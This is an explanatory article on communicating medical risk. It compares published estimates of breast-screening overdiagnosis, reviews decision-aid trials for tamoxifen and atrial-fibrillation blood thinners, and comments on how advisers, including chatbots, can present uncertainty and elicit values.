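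A recent review, *Mammographic screening*, puts the trial estimates at 11% to 22% and the full published range at 0% to 54%. Yaffe and Mainprize (2022), in *Overdetection of Breast Cancer*, argue that the figure used by Canada's official task force is much too high.

### The same test with different numbers

The NHS's *71 or over?* (2024), an English leaflet for older women, states that screening women aged 50 to 70 saves one life for every 200 screened. It says screening saves about 1,300 lives and leads to about 4,000 overdiagnoses each year, or roughly three overdiagnoses for each life saved. Cancer Australia, a government agency, estimates about eight lives saved and eight overdiagnoses per 1,000 women. ecancer's *Breast cancer screening programmes benefits outweigh harm* reports more favourable conclusions, reached in 2012 by EUROSCREEN, a working group from nine European countries.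 Duffy and colleagues' *Absolute numbers of lives saved and overdiagnosis* (2010) is more favourable still about the English programme.

| Source | Screening schedule | Deaths avoided per 1,000 women | Women overdiagnosed per 1,000 | Overdiagnosed for each death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS | Every 3 years, 50 to 70 | 5 | About 15 | 3 |
| Cancer Australia | Every 2 years, 50 to 74 | About 8 | About 8 | 1 |
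| EUROSCREEN | Every 2 years, 50 to 68 or 69 | 7 to 9 | 4 | About 0.5 |
| Duffy and colleagues | English programme, 20 years from age 50 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

The schedules differ, but that can't explain most of the gap in overdiagnosis, because the top and bottom rows both describe screening in England. Their estimates of deaths avoided are nearly the same, while their estimates of overdiagnosis differ more than sixfold.

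This affects what kind of decision a woman faces. Write D for how bad she thinks it would be to die of breast cancer, and T for how bad it would be to have treatment for a harmless one. Leaving aside false alarms and inconvenience, screening is worthwhile for her on the NHS figures if

5 × D > 15 × T

which means that unnecessary treatment must be less than a third as bad as dying of breast cancer. Plenty of women would accept that, but some might not, especially if they dread surgery. On the figures from Duffy and colleagues, screening is worthwhile unless unnecessary treatment is about two and a half times as bad as death, and hardly anyone thinks that. So one source makes screening a values-dependent choice and the other makes it close to a clear one. An AI system that quoted either without mentioning the other would have answered part of the question on the woman's behalf.

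The number of deaths avoided is also disputed. Breast Cancer UK's *Our position on the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2026) cites a European review that estimated 1.4 to 4.8 deaths avoided per 1,000 women invited, including those who never attend. The charity supports screening but notes that some researchers doubt screening prevents any breast cancer deaths, and that no study has shown a reduction in deaths from all causes.

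False alarms are easier to count, though their rate varies between countries. According to the main NHS leaflet (2025), 4 of every 100 women screened need further tests, and 1 of those 4 has cancer. That makes 30 false alarms per 1,000 women in each round, or about 210 over the seven rounds between ages 50 and 70 if the rate stays the same. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that issues advice on screening, relied on a model that predicted far more. AJMC, a US journal of managed care, reports the model's estimate as 1,376 false alarms and 14 overdiagnosed cancers per 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. Some women would have several false alarms, and the false alarm rate per round is about two and a half times the English rate.

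The main NHS leaflet describes overdiagnosis as the main risk of screening but gives no figure for overdiagnosis or for lives saved. This avoids printing a contested number, but a woman who reads the leaflet can't tell whether overdiagnosis affects 2 women in 1,000 or 200.

### Telling women about overdiagnosis

Hersch, Barratt and colleagues, in *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection* (2015), tested what happens when women do get a figure. They recruited 879 women aged 48 to 50 in New South Wales who had not had a mammogram in the past two years and had no strong family history of breast cancer. A computer randomly assigned each woman to one of two decision aids. Both covered deaths avoided and false alarms, but only one also explained overdetection, with numbers. About three weeks later, interviewers phoned the women without knowing which aid each had received.

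| Outcome | With overdetection | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Made an informed choice | 24% | 15% |
| Had adequate knowledge | 29% | 17% |
| Had a positive attitude to screening | 69% | 83% |
| Intended to be screened | 74% | 87% |

The extra information helped, but three-quarters of the women who received it still did not make an informed choice. Understanding the numbers seems to have been the main obstacle. When the researchers tested only whether women understood the concepts, 50% made an informed choice with the fuller aid, compared with 19% without it. Part of that gap was almost inevitable, since women who had never read about overdetection would struggle with questions on it.

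The fall in intentions did not lead to a similar fall in attendance. *Informing women about overdetection in breast cancer screening* followed the same women for two years, and by then 55.1% of those given the fuller aid and 56.0% of the others had been screened. Women given the fuller aid still understood more. Given the confidence interval, the true attendance rate in their group could be anywhere from about 48% to 62%, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The trial gives little support to the fear that mentioning overdiagnosis greatly reduces attendance. Some women may also have decided against screening and then gone anyway when invited, which would be a poor result for informed choice.

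The aid needed a single estimate of overdetection. *Current Challenges When Using Numbers in Patient Decision Aids* (Trevena, Bonner and colleagues, 2021) reports that the aid gave women a figure of 19 overdetected cancers per 1,000 women screened over 20 years, shown in an icon array. That is higher than any figure in the table of estimates above. An aid that used 2.3 might have taught the concept just as well and changed fewer minds. In a later study of how much overdetection women would accept, the same group showed them a wide range of levels because prominent published estimates were so far apart (Hersch, Copp and colleagues, 2020, *Authors’ response*).

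### Explaining why the invitations stop

Australia's national programme stops inviting women after age 74, although they can still have free mammograms. It generally doesn't explain why, and some women suspect ageism or cost-cutting. Smith, Cvejic and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Trial of Information for Older Women*, asked 376 women aged 70 to 74 to imagine receiving a final letter with a clear result. One group saw only the letter. The other two also received a short explanation, one as text and the other as an animation lasting under two minutes. These women were told about overdiagnosis, that the downsides of screening become more likely than the benefits with age, and that the decision was theirs.

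| Outcome | Letter only | With text | With animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made an informed choice | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Had adequate knowledge | 24% | 60% | 69% |
| Intended to continue screening | 83% | 64% | 51% |
| Unsure | 10% | 22% | 26% |
| Intended to stop | 7% | 14% | 23% |

At least half of the women who moved away from screening became unsure rather than deciding to stop. More women wanted to talk to their doctor after seeing the text (55%) or the animation (52%) than after seeing only the letter (37%). Those who saw the text or animation were no more worried about cancer, though they felt slightly less relieved by the letter.

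These gains came from a very brief message, but the scoring deserves caution. A woman had to score 30 out of 30 to count as having a positive attitude, so someone who scored 29 and wanted to continue screening counted as uninformed. The researchers tried other cut-offs and the main effects held. A bigger difficulty is that women may have scored well on knowledge partly for accepting a judgement on which experts differ. A follow-up paper, *Older Women’s Decision-Making After Receiving Information from a Screening Provider* (Smith, Haynes and colleagues, 2025), describes the gain as including better knowledge that the potential harms outweigh the benefits from age 75. Yet USPSTF's *Breast Cancer* (2024), the US Task Force's summary for clinicians, rates the evidence at that age as insufficient to judge the balance of benefits and harms. The trial report also cites a US model in which healthy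 women could continue to 78 or 80 with a balance similar to that at 50 to 74.

Of the 217 women whose written explanations the researchers could classify, 64% relied on what they already believed about screening or their own risk, 23% weighed the new information, and 13% deferred to their doctor or the programme.

### Chance, and doubt about the number

An icon array with 15 of 1,000 figures coloured shows that any of the women could, by chance, be among the 15 (aleatory uncertainty), but it doesn't show that the true number might be nearer 2 or 19 (epistemic uncertainty).

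A confidence interval shows only part of the uncertainty. The Slovenian interval of 25% to 43% reflects the uncertainty from the limited number of cancers, assuming the researchers' model is right. It doesn't reflect that a different method might give a much lower estimate. Most of the uncertainty about overdiagnosis comes from such differences in method, so a woman who saw only one study's interval would think the matter more settled than it is.

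Many communicators worry that people will trust them less if they admit doubt. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested this with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others saw a warning that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The range slightly reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in the people who produced it. The vague warning could reduce both.

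However, people often misread ranges. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, gave 995 people in the United States and Norway different summaries of a trial on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19, for which the evidence is weak. Of those who saw the margin of error, 73% misunderstood it. A plain-language statement of how sure researchers were worked better, raising the share of people in the United States who correctly judged the certainty of the benefit from 21% to 37%. The rise in Norway, from 43% to 53%, could have been due to chance. Adding the margin of error to the plain statement led more people to wrongly judge the evidence very uncertain.

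Some of these statements also made people less inclined to wear glasses. Among Americans who saw both the plain statement and the margin of error, the share likely to wear or recommend glasses during a surge was about 20 percentage points lower than among those who saw neither. That drop was sensible, given how weak the evidence was.

Other readers hardly react when told that evidence is uncertain. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) showed German adults one of eight summaries each about an invented tinnitus drug. Neither changing "studies show" to "studies indicate" nor varying the type of caveat made a clear difference to how effective people thought the drug was. Of those who read three caveats, including one about unpublished company studies, 47% still thought the drug might help, compared with 56%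 of those who read two. The caveats made no meaningful difference to whether people would take it.

There is less evidence on mammograms themselves. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups in which a confidence interval around the benefit confused less-educated women and lowered their trust, while more-educated women generally wanted patients to see it. *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice* reports an Italian trial of an aid that told women openly about the controversy over screening. Only 27% of the women given the aid showed they knew about the controversy afterwards, compared with 11% of those who read a standard brochure. More than 90% of both groups still intended to be screened.

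Margins of error can confuse readers, especially those with less schooling, but the experiments don't support leaving out the uncertainty. Many readers will pass over it, and a specific range seems to reduce trust less than a vague warning does. A woman could also take doubt about overdiagnosis to mean that nobody knows whether screening works, so the statement should make clear which number is in dispute.

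### A sentence a woman could use

An older NHS page, reposted in Clear Chemist's *Breast cancer screening*, introduced its figures with the words "There is debate about how many lives are saved by breast screening". It went on to give one best estimate for each outcome, so readers learned that experts disagreed but not by how much. A chatbot or leaflet could instead write:

"If 1,000 women have regular screening from age 50 to about 70, it prevents around 5 to 9 deaths from breast cancer. Between 2 and 19 of the women are treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them, though experts still dispute that number."

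The word "rare" would fit either end of that second range and hide the dispute. But the sentence still leaves out the 200 or so false alarms, the researchers who doubt that screening saves lives, and the woman's own risk, which could be well above average if her mother had breast cancer. It also presents 2 and 19 as equally credible, although the evidence for one may be better. An adviser could add a best estimate, such as the NHS figure of about 15, but should then name its source, because other experts would choose a different estimate.

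## Tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer: a choice that turns on values

Besides having mammograms, a woman at raised risk of breast cancer can take tamoxifen, a pill that blocks the effect of oestrogen on breast tissue. Doctors have long used it to treat breast cancer, and it also makes a first cancer less likely. The USPSTF advises US doctors to offer it, or one of a few similar drugs, to women aged 35 or over who are at raised risk of breast cancer and low risk of side effects. Experts disagree less about its harms than about overdiagnosis from mammograms. Tamoxifen lowers a woman's risk of breast cancer but raises her risks of blood clots and cancer of the womb lining, and she may well have hot flushes.

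### What the drug does to 1,000 women

Across four placebo-controlled trials, tamoxifen cut invasive breast cancers by 31%. USPSTF's *Medication Use to Reduce Risk of Breast Cancer* converts the trial results into numbers per 1,000 women over five years. But these numbers vary a good deal from woman to woman. *Women's decisions regarding tamoxifen for breast cancer prevention* (Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2009) describes an online decision aid, Guide to Decide, that gave each woman estimates based on her own age, race and medical history. One of the paper's two examples is a 50-year-old white woman whose biopsy found abnormal cells and who has a close relative who had breast cancer. The other is a 64-year-old black woman who has had her womb removed and has no close relative who had breast cancer.

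| Change per 1,000 women over five years | Pooled trials | Woman aged 50 | Woman aged 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 7 fewer | 24 fewer | 9 fewer |
| Broken bones | 3 fewer | 7 fewer | 4 fewer |
| Blood clots | 5 more | 9 more | 44 more |
| Cancer of the womb lining | 4 more | 12 more | Not applicable |
| Cataracts | 26 more | 10 more | 30 more |
| Hot flushes and other hormone symptoms | No pooled figure | 89 more | 121 more |

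The younger woman's choice depends on her values, because reasonable people could disagree about whether 24 fewer breast cancers are worth 12 womb cancers, nine clots and 89 cases of hot flushes. The older woman has much less to gain. Even before counting hot flushes and cataracts, she would have to think breast cancer about five times as bad as a clot (44 ÷ 9) to justify taking tamoxifen. Yet both women met the aid's entry requirement, a five-year risk of at least 1.66%. The USPSTF gives 3% as an example of a risk at which women are likely to gain more than they lose.

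One error in the aid's figures favors tamoxifen, and another counts against it. The figures are based on tamoxifen halving the risk of breast cancer, but the pooled estimate is a 31% reduction, which lowers the younger woman's benefit from 24 in 1,000 to 15. The aid also counts strokes among the clots, although strokes did not rise significantly in the pooled trials. The baseline risk is uncertain too. According to the USPSTF, given one woman who will develop breast cancer and one who won't, most calculators assign the higher risk to the right woman only 55% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

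Five years is also an awkward period for judging tamoxifen, because a table that stops there includes most of the serious harm but only part of the benefit. Women usually take the drug for five years at most, and the extra risk of clots and womb cancer fades after they stop, while the protection continues. With statins, a longer view adds years of pills and side effects along with the benefit. Cuzick, Sestak and colleagues (2015), in *Tamoxifen for prevention of breast cancer*, followed women at raised risk who had taken tamoxifen or a placebo for five years in the IBIS-I trial. *Oestradiol and breast cancer prevention* reports that after a median of 16 years, 7.0% of the tamoxifen group and 9.8% of the placebo group had developed breast cancer. That is 28 fewer women per 1,000, or a number needed to treat of 36.

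The trials have not shown that tamoxifen prevents deaths, either from breast cancer or overall. A woman may still want to avoid the diagnosis, the surgery and the fear, but a doctor or chatbot that told her the drug could save her life would go beyond the evidence.

### A quarter of the dose

The standard dose is 20 mg a day, and researchers have tested whether 5 mg would protect women with fewer side effects. The strongest support for the lower dose comes from TAM-01, a placebo-controlled trial with just over 500 women. *Pharmacological Prevention in Breast Cancer*, a 2025 review, reports 52% fewer new or recurrent breast lesions after about five years, with no significant increase in clots or womb cancer. The protection remained at ten years, although the women took the drug for only three.

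However, *Association of CYP2D6 genotype and tamoxifen metabolites with breast cancer recurrence* reports that 70% of the women had already had surgery for ductal carcinoma in situ and the rest had had other abnormal cells removed, so most were not healthy women worried about a first diagnosis. The evidence on harm is also less reassuring than it sounds. If about 250 women took the drug, even the full dose would have caused only about one extra womb cancer and one extra clot among them in five years, a difference too small for a trial of that size to detect.

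A separate trial, HOT, gave women on hormone replacement therapy 5 mg of tamoxifen a day. USPSTF reports a relative risk of 0.83 for invasive breast cancer, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.62, so the result is compatible with anything from a 58% reduction in risk to a 62% increase. *Targeting nuclear hormone receptors for the prevention of breast cancer* gives a more favourable result from the same trial, a 68% drop in cancers that respond to oestrogen, but this covers only some of the tumours. An AI should tell a healthy woman who asks about the low dose that it looks promising, but that most of the evidence comes from women who have already had abnormal cells removed. USPSTF's advice dates from 2019, and the panel is now updating it.

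### Six hundred women and three prescriptions

To test Guide to Decide, Fagerlin and colleagues wrote to 8,896 women in two US health systems, and 632 read the aid and answered the questions that followed. They were 59 years old on average, 95% were white and two-thirds had a degree. Their average five-year risk of breast cancer was 2.56%. Reading the aid and answering the questions took them 49 minutes on average, far longer than most appointments.

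The women learned a lot, with 63% correctly answering at least five of the six questions on whether tamoxifen makes a given outcome more or less likely. But only 6% thought they were likely to take the drug in the next year, and three months later just three women had started. Of those who did not expect to take it, 80% were worried about side effects, 59% thought the benefits weren't worth the risks, and 40% disliked the idea of a daily pill. Women who got all four questions about harms wrong were more inclined to take the drug. They made up 13% of the sample but 31% of those who thought they were likely to take it.

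That study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how much difference the aid made. *Informed choice about breast cancer prevention* (Korfage, Fuhrel-Forbis and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of a later version, which also covered raloxifene, a similar drug for women past the menopause. The results cover the 585 women who completed the three-month survey. One control group answered questions about the drugs at the start without seeing the aid, and a second got neither the questions nor the aid until three months had passed.

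| Outcome | Aid | Questions only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice straight away | 53% | 6% | Not measured |
| Informed choice at three months | 17% | 12% | 8% |
| Had decided against the drugs by three months | 55% | 34% | 30% |
| Had decided to take one by three months | 2 women | None | None |

The large early gain had nearly disappeared by three months, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The gain shrank mainly because women forgot what they had learned. A woman counted as knowledgeable if she got at least four of eight questions right, and the share of the aid group who did so fell from 62% to 25%. When the researchers combined the women's original knowledge scores with their later attitudes and decisions, 44% of the aid group had made an informed choice, compared with 3% of those who got only the questions. That seems a fairer test, because a woman who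 understood the drug when she turned it down hasn't made a worse decision if she later forgets the details.

Adding raloxifene may have made the aid harder to learn from. It now describes five risks and two benefits for each drug, and Korfage and colleagues suggest that so much information may have overwhelmed women, so they remembered less. A conference paper on studies of both versions is titled *Information Overload in Breast Cancer Decision Making: When two choices are too many*. A chatbot that lists every available drug in its first answer could cause the same problem.

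### Experiments inside the aid

The designers also used Guide to Decide to test whether an aid can itself bias people. They made two versions of each of five features, and a computer randomly assigned each woman to one of 16 combinations. Women read about either harms or benefits first. The aid showed risks in icon arrays or tables, gave side effects as totals or as extra cases, and used rates out of 100 or out of 1,000. Half the versions also included the chances of colon cancer, a heart attack and death from any cause.

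Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010) found in *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases* that women who read about tamoxifen's harms before its benefits viewed the drug more favorably than women who read about the benefits first. The information they read last seems to have influenced them more. Any leaflet or chatbot has to put something first, but the effect disappeared among women who also saw the chances of other diseases.

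However, Fagerlin, Smith and colleagues (2006) report in *Decision Aid Design Decisions Had Significant Impact on Patients' Knowledge, Risk Perceptions* that women who saw the figures for other diseases were less interested in learning more about tamoxifen. Perhaps breast cancer seemed less urgent next to heart disease. That would be a sensible change of perspective for some women, but it would distract others from a drug that might suit them.

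Whether an aid shows total cases or only the extra cases from the drug matters most for common symptoms. Of 1,000 women like the 50-year-old, 777 have hormone symptoms without tamoxifen and 866 have them with it. A woman who sees only the 866 may think the drug causes all of them, when it accounts for 89. Women who saw totals worried more about side effects and thought them more common. But women understood the side effects poorly when the aid gave the extra cases in text alone, and much better when it added icon arrays.

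Fagerlin, Smith and colleagues also found that women who saw icon arrays thought both breast cancer and tamoxifen's side effects were more likely, and were less inclined to take the drug. The team had reduced the bias from order and the confusion over extra cases, but every version of the aid still influenced women's opinions.

### Better or worse than average

Many women want to know whether their risk is above average. To test the effect of telling them, the team ran a separate experiment with 249 women in a hospital cafeteria (Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel, 2007, *If I'm better than average, then I'm ok?*). Each woman imagined that she had a 6% risk of breast cancer over five years and that a pill could halve it, so the pill's benefit was the same for all of them. Half the women read that the average risk was 3%, and the other half that it was 12%. The women told 3%, who believed their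 own risk was above average, were more willing to take the pill, with a mean rating of 2.79 against 2.23. They were also more likely to think it would reduce their risk significantly.

Because of this result, the team left comparisons with the average out of Guide to Decide. Schwartz (2009), in *Disclosure and rationality*, objects that this information can be relevant. A woman may care about having a normal risk for its own sake, much as she cares about being healthy. Another may hear "6%" and still feel that cancer happens to other people, and learning that her risk is twice the average could give her a more accurate impression. The same comparison could also lead someone who already overestimates her risk to overestimate it further.

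Evidence from users of the tamoxifen aid is less worrying than the cafeteria experiment. In *The distinct role of comparative risk perceptions*, Dillard, Ubel and colleagues (2011) found that women's sense of being above or below average risk predicted their anxiety and knowledge. But once the researchers controlled for actual risk and for how likely each woman thought she was to get cancer, this comparison didn't predict what she intended or did. Withholding the average from a woman who asks for it would be hard to justify. An AI system could give her the average, repeat her own risk with and without the drug, and explain that the average doesn't change what the drug would do for her.

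### Few takers: success or failure?

*Development of a personalized decision aid for breast cancer risk reduction* reports that more than 2.4 million women in the United States could benefit from these drugs, but under 1% of eligible women take them. It attributes this to doctors' difficulty in assessing risk, women's mistaken ideas about their own risk, and unfamiliarity with the drugs. On this view, a good decision aid should lead more women to take the drugs, and one that results in three prescriptions among hundreds of women has failed to prevent avoidable cancers.

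Guide to Decide provides some support for that view. After reading it, 38% of women rated their own chance of breast cancer the same with tamoxifen as without it. If they turned the drug down because they thought it wouldn't work for them, they were mistaken about the facts. Women at higher risk were also no more likely to intend to take it, although they had more to gain. The aid showed benefits over five years, which left out the protection that continues after women stop taking the pills.

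People may also dislike side effects more than their own priorities would justify. In *Reducing aversion to side effects in preventive medical treatment* (2007), 4,248 people considered a hypothetical treatment, with or without a small side effect. The net reduction in risk was 12 percentage points either way, but the side effect still put people off. Adding stick figures made them much less averse to it, but not because they judged the net benefit more accurately. An aversion that a drawing can shift so easily may not be a settled value that doctors have to respect.

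Fagerlin and colleagues reply that they designed the aid to inform women, not to persuade them to take tamoxifen. Most women understood that the drug reduces breast cancer, and those who knew least about its harms were the most interested. The average participant's risk was below the 3% that the USPSTF uses as its example, and the trials have not shown that the drug saves lives. A woman in that position who declines the drug to avoid five years of hot flushes and a higher risk of clots may have judged her own interests well. *Perceptions of Racially and Ethnically Diverse Women at High Risk* reports on interviews with 21 women who used another aid, RealRisks. Of the 20 who decided against the drugs, many described the decision as informed, and one said she simply didn't want to put anything in her body.

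The success argument is more convincing for women at modest risk, who made up most of this study, but the failure argument is stronger for a woman at 5% risk who believes the drug can't help her. Uptake figures combine both groups. They also depend on who makes the offer. USPSTF cites a pooled estimate of 16.3% across 26 studies, far above the rate for Guide to Decide, and *Motivators and barriers of tamoxifen use as risk-reducing medication* notes that a doctor's recommendation influences what women choose. Doctors may be clearing up misunderstandings, or patients may find it hard to say no to them.

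Informed-choice scores don't fully settle the question either. Korfage and colleagues measured attitudes by asking women how good a choice the drug was "for me", then checked whether the answer matched their intention to take it. These questions are nearly the same, so a woman can pass the check by saying that tamoxifen is wrong for her and that she won't take it, without anyone learning how she weighs cancer against blood clots.

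### Finding out what matters to someone

Values clarification tries to get at those weights. Designers use several kinds of exercise, shown here with questions for the 50-year-old woman:

| Exercise | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | From 0 to 10, how important is it to you to avoid breast cancer? Hot flushes? | She can give everything a 10 |
| Ranking | Put breast cancer, womb cancer, clots and hot flushes in order, worst first | The order ignores how likely each one is |
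| Trade-off | To prevent one breast cancer, how many extra women with hot flushes would be acceptable? | It is hard to answer, and a suggested number can sway her |
| Open question | What worries you about taking this drug, or about not taking it? | The answer may not point to either option |

Asking people to rank the outcomes seems to favour the drug, because almost everyone would rank breast cancer as worse than hot flushes. The trade-off question also takes the numbers into account. For each breast cancer it prevents, tamoxifen causes about four extra cases of hormone symptoms in women like the 50-year-old (89 ÷ 24) and about 13 in women like the 64-year-old (121 ÷ 9). Leaving the other harms aside, a woman willing to accept ten extra cases per cancer prevented would have reason to take it if she were like the 50-year-old, but not if she were like the 64-year-old. An open question can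 bring up things no list would include, such as having a mother who was disabled by a stroke.

Schwartz uses two invented women to show how much personal values affect the decision to take a pill that halves a 6% risk of breast cancer. Both score their health from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). The first gives life with breast cancer 0.8 and life with hot flushes 0.95. Multiplying each outcome's score by its probability and adding the results gives her 0.988 if she declines the pill and 0.944 if she takes it, so she should decline. The second gives life with breast cancer 0.6 and doesn't mind hot flushes at all. She should take the pill, because she gets 0.987 with it and 0.976 without it.

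Hot flushes are the mildest outcome, but they determine the first woman's choice because the example assumes that the pill causes them in 95% of users. In Guide to Decide's figures for the 50-year-old, the drug causes hormone symptoms in only 89 extra women per 1,000. If the first woman had those figures, the harm from hot flushes would be 0.089 × 0.05 = 0.0045, and the benefit from lower cancer risk would be 0.024 × 0.2 = 0.0048. These almost cancel out, so her choice would depend on the other harms. An AI system that recorded her values perfectly but mistook the total cases of symptoms for the extra cases caused by the drug would still give her the wrong answer.

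The evidence that these exercises improve decisions is encouraging but indirect. In the Cochrane review, people who used aids with values clarification more often chose in line with their values, but those aids also gave them better information, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the exercises. *Clarifying values*, a 2013 review, found no single best way to design the exercises and found that designers rarely based them on a theory of how people make decisions.

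### Preferences formed while answering

All these exercises assume that the woman already has preferences, but she has never had to decide how many hot flushes she would accept to prevent one breast cancer. Psychologists use the term "constructed preference" for one that someone works out in response to a question. The wording, the order and the examples can all shape it.

The tamoxifen studies show signs of this. In the trial by Korfage and colleagues, only 7% of the women who answered questions without seeing the aid knew enough about the drugs, yet 62% said taking one was a poor choice for them. They may have been expressing a general dislike of pills, which is a real preference, but few can have been weighing these particular drugs. In the earlier experiment, Ubel and colleagues changed women's opinions just by reordering the same facts.

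Korfage and colleagues also worried that asking about the drugs might prompt women to look them up, so they gave one control group no questions at the start. After three months, 34% of the women who had answered those questions had decided against the drugs, compared with 30% of the women who had not been asked. With only about 100 women in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

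Asking a woman about her values may shape them, but an adviser can check whether her answer is stable. It could ask the trade-off question twice, starting once from one extra case of hot flushes and working up, and once from 50 and working down. If she stops near ten both times, her answer is worth using. If she stops at two the first time and 30 the second, neither number is much use, and averaging them would hide the problem. The adviser could then tell her which choice each answer favours, ask which feels closer to what she wants, and suggest that she come back to the question another day. Delaying this decision does little harm. Korfage and colleagues counted a woman as having made an informed choice if she understood the drugs, felt neutral about them and had not yet decided.

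## Blood thinners for atrial fibrillation: aids before the visit and during it

Most people with atrial fibrillation who discuss a blood thinner with a doctor agree to take it, whereas few women who read about tamoxifen decide to take it. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular and often fast heartbeat that lets blood collect and clot in the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain can cause a stroke. *Effectiveness of shared decision making strategies for stroke prevention* (Ozanne, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk of stroke at four to five times that of people without the condition. Blood thinners, or anticoagulants, cut the risk by about 65% but make serious bleeding more likely.

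Researchers have tested decision aids about blood thinners for atrial fibrillation both before and during the appointment. Their trials help show when an aid does the most good if the whole visit lasts about 20 minutes.

### Two men and their numbers

Doctors usually estimate stroke risk with a score called CHA2DS2-VASc. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, diseased arteries, being female and being 65 to 74, and two points each for being 75 or over and for an earlier stroke. A second score, HAS-BLED, estimates bleeding risk from factors such as age, uncontrolled blood pressure, heavy drinking and certain painkillers.

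Take two invented men. One is 76 and has high blood pressure that his tablets don't fully control, so he has three points for stroke and two for bleeding. The other is 68 and otherwise healthy, with one point on each score. Vale of York CCG's *Patient / Healthcare Professional Decision Aid* (2016), a leaflet from a local NHS body in England, gives estimates from NICE, which writes national guidance for the health service:

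| Of 1,000 people with the same scores, in one year | Man aged 76 | Man aged 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Have a stroke if nobody takes a blood thinner | 37 | 6 |
| Have a stroke despite the drug | 12 | 2 |
| Avoid a stroke because of the drug | 25 | 4 |
| Have a major bleed with or without the drug | 7 | 3 |
| Have a major bleed because of the drug | 12 | 4 |

Leaving aside the nuisance of the tablets, the older man should take the drug if he thinks a stroke is more than about half as bad as a major bleed (12 ÷ 25 = 0.48), as nearly everyone would. The benefit is also large for a preventive treatment. Among 1,000 people like him, a blood thinner prevents 25 strokes in one year, whereas a statin takes ten years to prevent 25 heart attacks and strokes among 1,000 people at 10% risk.

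The younger man's choice is much closer. The drug prevents four strokes and causes four major bleeds, so he has reason to take it only if he thinks a stroke is enough worse than a bleed to justify taking tablets every day.

These estimates date from 2014, and some newer drugs cause less bleeding. In the trials that Vale of York CCG summarises, 36 of every 1,000 people on warfarin, the oldest blood thinner, had a major bleed each year, compared with 21 on apixaban. A chatbot that used the 2014 figures for someone considering apixaban would probably exaggerate the risk of bleeding.

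### Why guidelines favour treatment, and what they leave open

The US guideline, as summarized in the American Heart Association's slides (AHA 2023), strongly recommends a blood thinner for people whose stroke risk is at least 2% a year. It considers treatment reasonable at about 1% to 2% and classes anything under 1% as low risk. At a 2% risk, a drug that cuts strokes by 65% prevents 13 strokes a year per 1,000 people treated. Strokes from atrial fibrillation tend to cause more disability and death than other strokes, while doctors can treat many of the bleeds that blood thinners cause.

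A high bleeding score does not by itself rule out treatment. The guideline advises doctors to use the score to find treatable causes of bleeding. If the 76-year-old's doctor got his blood pressure under control, his bleeding score would fall from two to one, and the extra bleeds would fall from 12 per 1,000 to 4. The European guideline advises against using bleeding scores to decide whether to start or stop treatment, according to Medicom's *Guidelines for the management of atrial fibrillation*, a conference report. It also drops the point for being female from the stroke score, so a woman can have a lower stroke score in Europe than in the United States with the same medical history.

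The 68-year-old's risk group depends on which estimate is used. The US guideline equates one point in a man with a yearly risk of roughly 1% to 2%, which would make treatment reasonable for him. The NICE estimate for one point is 0.6%, which would put him in the low-risk group. Under the US guideline, doctors should go by yearly risk rather than points, so an adviser should say which estimate it has used.

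For someone well above the threshold, much of the remaining discussion is about which drug to take. People on warfarin need blood tests, weekly at first and then at least every 12 weeks, and have to keep their intake of foods such as broccoli and cabbage fairly steady. The newer drugs don't require those tests or any change in diet. But their protection may fade 12 to 24 hours after a dose, which matters to someone who often forgets tablets, and some patients can't afford them. US doctors now prefer the newer drugs for most patients because they lead to fewer deaths, strokes and brain bleeds than warfarin. In England, NICE's *Quality statement 3* gives patients who take a blood thinner the chance to discuss the pros and cons of each type with a doctor at least once a year.

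Patients can also decline treatment altogether, and an aid should make that plain. The York leaflet describes five drugs side by side and says the choice among them is the reader's, but it has no column for taking none. A strong recommendation is a good reason for a doctor to advise treatment, but the doctor can't learn from it how much a particular patient fears bleeding, perhaps because they saw a relative die of it.

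### STEP-UP AF

Ozanne and colleagues ran STEP-UP AF at six US academic medical centres between December 2020 and July 2023. They believe it is the largest randomised trial of decision aids. They compared two online aids with nearly the same content. Both estimated the patient's own risks of stroke and bleeding and compared the drugs on cost, daily routine and interactions with food and other medicines. Patients used the first aid alone, at home or in the clinic just before the appointment, and could go through its content in any order. Clinicians went through the second with the patient during the visit, in person or by sharing a screen.

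The researchers randomised patients and clinicians separately. Half the patients got the patient aid. About half the 107 clinicians used the in-visit aid with all their study patients, and the rest used it with none. Randomising by clinician is a form of cluster randomisation, and it avoids asking a clinician to use a tool with one patient and then forget about it with the next. The two randomisations created four groups, with 1,117 patients in the analysis.

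The study had three main outcomes. Observers watched recordings of the visits and scored, from 0 to 100, how far clinicians involved patients in the decision. Patients answered seven true-or-false questions about atrial fibrillation and its treatment, and filled in the decisional conflict questionnaire.

| Average after adjustment | Usual care | Patient aid only | In-visit aid only | Both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
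| Involvement of the patient, out of 100 | 31.6 | 35.4 | 44.5 | 43.7 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 76% | 84% | 82% | 84% |
| Decisional conflict, out of 100 (lower is better) | 25.8 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 19.5 |

Compared with usual care, using both aids together raised involvement by 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 8.0 to 16.2) and lowered decisional conflict by 6.3 points (3.1 to 9.6). The in-visit aid alone did about as well. People learned just as much from the patient aid alone, but it raised involvement by only 3.8 points, and its effect on decisional conflict could have been due to chance.

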